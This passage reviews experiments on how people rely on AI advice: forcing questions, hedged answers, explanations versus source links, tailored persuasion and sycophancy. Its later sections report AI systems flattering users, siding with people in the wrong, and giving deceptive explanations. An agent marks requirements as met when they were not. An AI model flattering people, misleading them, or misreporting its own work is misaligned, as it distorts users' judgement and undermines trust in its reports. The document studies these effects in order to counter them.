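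Unlike the radiologists, these physicians often made good use of advice that came after their own answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in only 12. The researchers compared the revised answers with the same physicians' first answers, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The format probably helped too. The physicians received a written account of each disagreement and had to decide whether to revise, whereas the radiologists had to find the disagreements among 33 items and saw only a flag and a percentage.

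Asking physicians to decide first may also have made the advice worse. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. If so, the AI was less likely to suggest a diagnosis the physician had overlooked. A designer can avoid this by having the AI complete its assessment before it receives the physician's.

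The trial did not measure which arrangement better protects physicians from wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and a total score does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The AI alone scored slightly higher on average than either group of physicians, so following it was usually a good idea. Deciding first is most likely to help when the AI makes errors that the clinician would not have made alone, and this trial probably contained few such errors.

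A much smaller study of rare diseases also found no clear advantage for deciding first. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some specialists consulted an AI after making their own diagnosis and others used it while they worked. Both approaches led to substantially better diagnoses than working without the AI, and using it throughout worked about as well as deciding first, or better.

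### When advice becomes more persuasive

Other interface features can also change how people respond to both good and bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with it. The researchers then looked separately at cases where the advice could correct a physician's mistake and cases where it could mislead the physician.

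| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong alone, adopted the AI's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right alone, resisted the AI's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Without a supporting citation, physicians kept a right answer 92% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 34% of the time. They seem to have mostly stuck with their own answers, as the radiologists did, but a designer who saw only the 92% would think they were good at spotting the AI's errors. With a citation, the pattern reversed. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so persuasive answers may simply have seemed better supported.

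### Biased advice in mental-health emergencies

In some cases, forcing people to think may not even protect them from bad advice. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) report the experiment on psychiatric violence risk that *AI Watchdog* cites, in which forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Users who complain that such a design wastes their time may well be right.

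Bias may be especially hard to correct with a forcing function because it often shows only when someone compares many cases. For example, an AI might rate one patient as likely to become violent and another as unlikely to, although they have the same history and behaviour and differ in ethnicity. Someone who sees only the first patient may find the high rating plausible however long they think about it. A forcing function can prompt them to look more closely at that patient, but it does not show them the second patient, whose rating would reveal the bias.

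Changing the wording of the advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental-health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a biased AI only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

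A flag takes no more effort to read than a recommendation, so users have no obvious reason to like it less. But it may influence them less when the AI is right as well as when it is biased. Before replacing recommendations with flags, a hospital would need to know how many good decisions it would lose.

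## Questions that make people examine an AI's plan or analysis

AI agents often plan several steps before carrying them out, so the person checking them has to judge the approach as well as the result. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment in which software engineers approved 82% of an AI's coding plans. Most of those plans may have been good, so the figure doesn't show that the engineers were careless. But in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

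One remedy is to ask people questions about the AI's work before they approve it. *It makes you think* (2025) showed people AI-written critiques of an AI's suggestions while they drew up shortlists. The critiques prompted critical thinking, but the evidence was qualitative and came from 24 participants. Ghosh and colleagues later measured whether questions about a plan help people find its errors.

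### Five writing tasks with planted errors

The researchers recruited 214 people online, mostly in the UK, and gave each five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that followed it. GPT-4o had written both in advance, so everyone judged the same text. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

| Task | Planted error in the plan |
|---|---|
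| Library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | One step emphasises the positives, though many reviews are negative |
| Persuasive essay on importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of council minutes for the mayor | No step covers follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Summary of new findings on Anne Frank's death | Two unnecessary steps, including one on the importance of her diary |

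Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, completed their group's task, then rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. Good feedback could earn them a bonus. The control group of 60 clicked a button to proceed. A second group of 45 had to pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in it, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A third group of 50 answered what-if questions by choosing the most critical step and describing what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 answered both kinds of question.

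The researchers compared the feedback with the planted errors and counted people as overreliant if they accepted a flawed plan or draft. This scoring assumes the AI made no other mistakes. But the council summary says a motion passed unanimously, while the minutes say only that it carried. A participant who reported only this discrepancy would have given useful feedback but still missed the planted error.

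### Which questions reduced overreliance

Overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions, with the control group and the group that got both kinds in between. Only the difference between assumption and what-if questions was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies that it was at most about 19 percentage points. According to the abstract, assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the experiment did not show that they reduced it compared with asking no questions. Underreliance was also lowest with assumption questions, but none of the differences between groups was significant.

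Even the one significant difference is less certain than it looks. The test treated 285 pieces of feedback as independent, although they came from 95 people who each judged three flawed plans. If some people are consistently better at finding errors, the test overstates the evidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for such differences between people and between tasks. Its results appear to contradict those of the simpler analysis.

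| | Assumption questions | Both kinds | No questions | What-if questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for accurate feedback, unadjusted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Accurate feedback, adjusted model | 33% | 42% | 52% | 58% |

In the model, the odds that people gave accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with assumption questions as without questions (plausible range 0.27 to 0.75). Taken at face value, this result means the questions made people considerably worse at judging the AI's work.

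A likelier explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts mistakes. The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the unadjusted figures. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted figures show lower accuracy there. In one passage, the researchers interpret an odds ratio below 1 as meaning fewer mistakes. If the coding is backwards, adjusted accuracy was 67% with assumption questions and 48% with no questions, which would be stronger evidence for the questions than the simpler analysis provides.

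That is still a guess, and it would not resolve another discrepancy. The paper gives two *p*-values for the comparison between assumption questions and no questions, 0.002 and 0.33. The second is corrected for multiple comparisons, but such a correction should have raised 0.002 only to about 0.01. Settling this would require reanalysing the data. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that assumption questions led to less overreliance than what-if questions on these tasks, but whether either is better than no questions remains open.

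People who answered assumption questions changed their readiness ratings more often than the control group. This difference was no longer significant after adjustment, and changing a rating doesn't necessarily improve it.

### Why assumption questions may have worked better

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easy to examine because each step of a plan already contains some, while a what-if question requires people to imagine a change and trace its consequences. The what-if question also had people choose one step from the plan, which gives them little reason to notice a missing step. The assumption questions covered every step, and people looked at several on average, although they had to look at only one.

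The assumption questions may also have given away some of the answers. One assumption listed under the last step of the council plan was that action items "are not the focus of executive awareness", which comes close to naming the missing step. One option under the flawed step of the app-review plan mentioned a balanced view of positives and negatives. Participants who opened these steps got a hint that the what-if group did not get.

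GPT-4o helped write these options, so a commercial product could offer similar ones. But part of the benefit would then come from a second look by the AI rather than from people thinking harder. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking another group to name the assumptions without giving them options.

### How people rated the questions

Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. Participants rated assumption questions as the least demanding, but the difference was significant only against the combined version. They rated the combined version as the most helpful, significantly above either kind of question alone. This advantage was modest. The reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen helpfulness rating for the combined version would be higher than one for the assumption questions about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

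According to the abstract, participants found what-if questions the most helpful, and the researchers conclude that perceived and actual helpfulness diverged. But the combined version had the highest ratings, and the ratings for what-if and assumption questions did not differ significantly. The data support the narrower claim that people thought both kinds of question together helped them more than assumption questions alone, with no sign that adding what-if questions reduced overreliance further. A designer who relied on the ratings would have given users extra work for no measured gain. The group with both kinds of question did not do significantly worse, so this is not a full reversal.

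These ratings also don't fit the idea that people give lower ratings to whatever makes them work, since the combined version required the most work. Participants may have valued anything that gave them something to write, because they were rating how much the questions helped with feedback, and good feedback could earn a bonus. The control group had no questions to rate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would prefer to have none.

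The interviews are more informative on that point. Twelve other people thought aloud while reviewing the AI's work with assumption questions, with what-if questions, and with neither, in varying order, and then compared the three.

| | Assumption questions | What-if questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked most | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Best for critical thinking | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Least useful | 3 | 1 | 7 |
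| Would keep for everyday work | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The other two participants wanted to keep both kinds of question for everyday work, so ten of the twelve would have kept some form of forcing. The most popular form also had the lowest overreliance in the online experiment. These preferences are evidence against a general dislike of forcing functions, and they are consistent with the first forcing experiment, in which people on average leaned towards wanting to use such designs.

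This is not strong evidence. With twelve people, the true share who would keep some questions could be from about 55% to 95%. A researcher was also listening, and thinking aloud may have affected the participants' preferences, as it may have in the nutrition study.

People who disliked the assumption questions mostly did so when the AI's reasoning already seemed clear to them. One participant said the questions had made their evaluation more structured and thought they could help when there was more uncertainty, but would still leave them off by default. This suggests asking the questions selectively, though a designer would need some way to tell which plans are doubtful. If users decide when to see the questions, they may skip them on a flawed plan that looks fine.

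### Listing the assumptions instead of asking

An interface can also list the AI's assumptions, which takes less effort from the user. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with an agent that browses the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged its answers using three kinds of summary. They judged correctly 57% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 63% with a short text linked to evidence, and 77% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Ratings and performance agreed, as the checklist also had the best average preference rank, though only just ahead of the text. However, each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

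The researchers then built the checklist into a fuller interface and compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's actions. Twelve new participants each judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each interface. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface (calculated from the reported averages), an overreliance rate of 46%. But their confidence in those mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

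The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements were the cause. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met still got one. The sample is too small to show that listing assumptions has no effect on overreliance, but the findings give designers a reason not to treat users' confidence as a sign that a list is working.

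### Showing what other analyses would have found

Some AI results are misleading without being wrong. A data analyst must choose the variables and the statistical model, and different defensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on one analysis by an AI agent if they can also see other analyses.

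The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. They considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. Each participant saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result for one question. For the other question, half the participants saw three analyses and half saw all nine.

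Participants gave their best estimate before and after seeing the AI's work. The researchers then calculated the weight they had given to the extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (extreme result − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and moves to 8 has given it a weight of 6/8, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely. When someone saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight from the most extreme result in the direction that person had moved.

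| | Change when people saw several analyses | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Mental load from the task's complexity (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Productive effort spent on learning (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |
| Time spent reviewing (seconds) | +138 | 103 to 173 |

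The fall in weight was large, at 0.63 on a standardised scale, compared with rises of 0.40 and 0.31 for the first two kinds of mental load. People's final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results. Two-thirds of participants preferred the display with several analyses, even though it took more time and effort. With 48 people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so a majority probably prefers it. As in the interviews about plans, the design that took more effort was both more popular and better for people's judgement.

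The experiment probably overstates how much the display would help in practice, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. People who saw a typical result would have had less to correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also excluded very high and very low weights, a step they had not planned. "Overreliance" has a different meaning here, because the extreme analysis was defensible. The experiment shows that people put less weight on an unrepresentative result when they also see other results, but it doesn't show that they become better at catching a wrong one.

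Unlike a forcing question, the display also supplies the alternatives. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model. This may help explain why what-if questions did poorly with AI-written plans: people may not know what else the AI could have done. Showing them a few alternatives avoids that difficulty but takes more computing and gives them more to read.

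Three analyses may be enough. Compared with three, nine analyses lowered the weight on extreme results slightly further and slightly raised mental load, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

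## Language-model answers that admit uncertainty

In most experiments so far, the AI recommended one option from a short list. A language model usually answers in sentences, and its wording affects how much people believe it. The same wrong answer can come with "I'm not sure, but", with a paragraph of supporting detail, or with a list of links. If one of these features is equally common in right and wrong answers, it may raise people's ratings, but it won't help them judge which answers are right.

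### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw AI answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

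One group saw only plain answers. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
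| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |

People who saw first-person hedges made more correct decisions than people who saw plain answers, but they were less confident in the AI and wanted to use it less. All three differences were statistically significant, so this is a full reversal. Impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from plain answers on any of these measures.

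The low ratings were reasonable, though. The AI was wrong half the time, and people without it did better than people who saw its plain answers. If anything, the group with plain answers rated the system too highly.

In an exploratory analysis, people shown plain answers followed the wrong ones 67% of the time. People shown first-person hedges followed 48% of the wrong answers that had a hedge and 56% of those that did not. Seeing some hedges may have made them warier of the AI's unhedged answers too, but these figures come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable.

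The researchers chose at random which answers got hedges, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. But more than half of the participants who saw hedges believed the AI used them when it had trouble answering, for example because it had found conflicting information. Acting on that belief, people in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges therefore worked more like a cognitive forcing function than a warning about particular answers.

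Hedges placed at random are less useful when the AI is more accurate, because they also make people doubt right answers. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those estimates held for other systems, adding a hedge would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for impersonal hedges. Current models answer most factual questions more reliably than that, so their hedges need to appear mainly on doubtful answers.

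### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People rely more on answers that sound more certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of the time with "I'm completely sure it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

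In the medical experiment, by contrast, people agreed with 73% of the answers that opened with first-person hedges. The details and links that followed may have outweighed the hedges, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's wording when it is likely to be right. The 301 participants read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being right.

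The models' internal confidence and people's estimates can be compared by how often each gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The models' internal confidence did it 75% to 78% of the time, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations did it only about 59% or 60% of the time. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

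The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the models' internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the cases where the wording matched that confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Yet the matched wording did not improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. People can learn from an honest hedge that an answer is doubtful, but they also need a way to find a better one. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, whereas those in this one had to rely on their own knowledge of subjects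 such as high school physics, which was usually no better than the model's.

A hedge can also show people which parts of an answer to check. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people researched cars with a language model, and the interface highlighted the parts of the model's answers that were least certain. The highlighting more than doubled people's accuracy, mainly when the model was wrong, and did not make the experience worse. In another study, highlighting the least certain code did not help programmers, but highlighting the code they would probably need to edit did. So a system can warn people without lowering its ratings, at least when the warning directs them to the part that needs checking.

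### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People thought answers with short explanations were more likely to be right than answers with none, and answers with long explanations more likely still. But the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the test described above, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores are low partly because the wording often did not match the model's confidence.

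The researchers had set the length of the explanations, so it did not indicate whether an answer was right. They suggest that people read them superficially and took length as a sign of quality. According to Passi and colleagues, people often treat fluency and speed the same way. An AI can write a long, fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and training on human preferences may encourage it to do so.

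Participants in the length experiment estimated the probability that an answer was right and did not rate their satisfaction with it. The experiment therefore shows that longer answers are more convincing, but not whether people enjoy them more.

### Explanations and sources

In a newer experiment, people also rated the answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people had got wrong without help. A fictional language model answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search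 the web.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | | | | |
| Participant correct | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| **AI wrong** | | | | |
| Participant followed it (overreliance) | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

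Explanations roughly doubled the rating of the justification, but people rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones (5.51 and 5.52). Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong, 65% of participants who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation. Similarly, in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), an AI that called a false headline true was more convincing when it gave a deceptive explanation.

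Sources affected reliance differently. People who saw links to sources followed more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Their ratings also reflected, at least slightly, whether the answer was correct, because they rated the justification about half a point higher when the AI was right.

People rated explanations above sources but overrelied on the AI more when given explanations. With half the AI's answers wrong, participants were right about 53% of the time with sources alone, 52% with both and 48% with explanations alone. A designer choosing between explanations and sources by the justification ratings would have picked explanations, the less helpful feature. But if people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct about 74% of the time with both features and 69% with sources alone. The highest-rated version would then also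 lead to the most correct decisions, though people would still catch fewer of the AI's errors with it than with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links but did not open any. Those who opened a link also rated the justification lower (4.08 against 4.87). This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of checking, because people who open links may be more careful anyway. In a preliminary study, 16 people who were thinking aloud opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the main experiment.

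The links were real and mostly accurate. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, and links raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. Fabricated or irrelevant links might therefore raise ratings without helping people catch errors.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the other explained wrong answers. They also rated the contradictory justifications lower, at 5.13 compared with 5.59. Only three of the twelve questions had such explanations, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. Even so, most people accepted the answers with contradictory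 explanations and rated the justifications well above the middle of the scale.

### Arguments tailored to the reader

An AI can also change people's decisions without changing their opinion of it. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's (2026) *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers had removed the companies' names and chosen stocks that could reasonably be ranked in any order.

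For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and age. It might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The other half got arguments based on the same facts about the companies, but without the personal references. Separately, the AI matched its writing style to the personality of half the participants. This had no clear effect on their rankings or their opinion of the AI.

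| | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Quality of the AI's responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| The AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Would return to the AI (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailored arguments also moved people's rankings closer to the AI's, even though people noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced. The tailoring had no significant effect on any of seven ratings of the AI, including the three in the table and others for trust, intelligence and likeability. Flattery, by comparison, tends to raise an AI's ratings.

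The evidence that tailoring changed decisions is not entirely consistent. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each stock. During the conversation, these ratings shifted towards the AI's favourite and away from its least favourite by about 27 points without tailoring and 28 with it. Tailoring changed how people ranked the stocks, but apparently not how willing they were to invest in them. The decisions also involved no real money.

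Rahman and colleagues also found that people who disagreed most with the AI at first moved furthest towards its ranking, although they were less inclined to think it was right. They also had further to move, and as a share of the distance available, they moved no more than anyone else. Their larger shift therefore may not mean that they were following advice they doubted.

The experiment shows that ratings can fail to reflect a change in what people decide. It does not show that tailoring causes overreliance or worse decisions, because no ranking was correct. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of who the participant was. The AI used each person's circumstances to defend that ranking, and would have used them to defend the opposite one. So although good financial advice should depend on a client's circumstances, the tailoring here was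 not a sign that the ranking suited the participant.

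## Flattering and directive answers that users rate highly

Tailoring an argument to its reader changed people's decisions but not their ratings of the AI. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can change both. Users may also give high ratings to an AI that makes their decisions for them. Two large studies measured how people rate such answers. In one, people received either flattering advice or criticism, chosen at random. The other analysed the ratings people gave to ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

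### Advice on personal conflicts

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 2,000 posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, eleven AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Such agreement can be hard to recognise as flattery. In an example from Stanford University (2026), someone had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and the model wrote that their actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

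The researchers then ran three experiments with people in the United States. In the first, 804 people each imagined having written one of four such posts and read an AI's reply. The reply either said they were not in the wrong, as GPT-4o had concluded, or agreed with the forum that they were. In the second, 801 people did the same, but the researchers told some of them the reply came from a person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed this chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

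On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how right they had been, the quality of the advice and how likely they were to return to the same adviser. The score for willingness to repair the relationship combined three items on apologising, making things better and changing something about oneself. Two scores from 0 to 7 measured trust in the adviser's competence and integrity. The table shows how much higher or lower each rating was with sycophantic advice than with critical advice.

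| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, AI or human adviser | Real conflict (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Trust in competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
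| Trust in integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

All these differences were statistically significant. Calculated from the published percentages, average willingness to repair the relationship in the real conflicts was about 4.9 after criticism and 4.4 after flattery, so both groups leaned towards making amends. People also rated the critical chatbot's quality fairly highly, at about 5.1, compared with 5.6 for the sycophantic one.

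Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages written after critical advice and 50% of those written after sycophantic advice. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a rating scale, though nobody had to send the message.

In the second experiment, when people thought a reply came from an AI, they rated its quality 0.64 points lower and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points less than when they thought it came from a person. Yet the supposed source had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A warning that advice comes from an AI could therefore lower its ratings without reducing its influence.

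### Whether the flattery did harm

In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is treated as the right answer. By that standard the result is a full reversal, because people gave higher ratings to the advice that moved them away from the verdict. But forum users are strangers who have heard only one side of the story. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter by Meng about the study, acknowledges that any single human baseline is imperfect.

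The real conflicts have no agreed verdict. The critical chatbot had instructions to find fault with everyone, so it may have persuaded some people to apologise for things that were not their fault. The third experiment therefore shows that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side and that its stance affects how they see the conflict, but not that the critical chatbot gave them a more accurate view.

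None of the three experiments had a neutral group, so criticism may account for part of each difference. Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that people often took neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people considered a conflict, and those who talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person significantly more, or consider that person's perspective significantly less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, but this result is some reason to think flattery alone does less harm than the table suggests.

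Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and choose which they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say they felt understood and found the conversation easy, while those who preferred the challenging AI more often praised its advice as objective. In another experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic AI above the neutral one for emotional support, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A designer who asked only which AI people preferred would not learn that they rated its advice no better.

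More flattery does not necessarily raise ratings further. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to flatter strongly. In two further experiments, 200 people discussed policy questions and 198 got feedback on their emails, each with one version of the model. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test.

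Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, which was probably too few to detect a difference in rated quality as small as the one Cheng and colleagues found. The harm is also unclear, because the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. The large differences in accuracy came from tests in which a simulated user pressed the model on factual questions, and participants may never have seen it abandon a correct answer.

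### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a wider range of answers, including those that tell users what to do. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Because the researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really valued or did afterwards, they measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have such an effect.

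The research covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The table gives approximate frequencies from Anthropic's own account of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
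|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI supports a questionable belief (1 in 245) | AI confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgements | User regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong (1 in 210) | User hands over moral judgement altogether (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | User regularly asks what to do about significant matters (1 in 113) | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

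About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The AI most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. Users generally sought out verdicts and scripts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and usually accepted what they got.

The AI's severity ratings are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an AI that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level in all but the severe cases. The test is therefore a weak check on the line between mild and moderate, which determines which conversations count as flagged in the analysis of user ratings.

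For that analysis, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern held across topics, so it does not arise simply because people rate conversations about their relationships higher than help with code.

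These ratings are much weaker evidence about preferences than an experiment would give. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user who gave a thumbs-up after Claude scripted a message to an ex-partner may have liked something else about the conversation. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and may have done so mostly when a conversation was unusually good or bad. Most importantly, nobody rated an alternative answer to the same question, so the data cannot show that users would have rated a less directive answer lower. The researchers argue only that ratings should have been lower if users noticed this quality in a conversation and disliked it.

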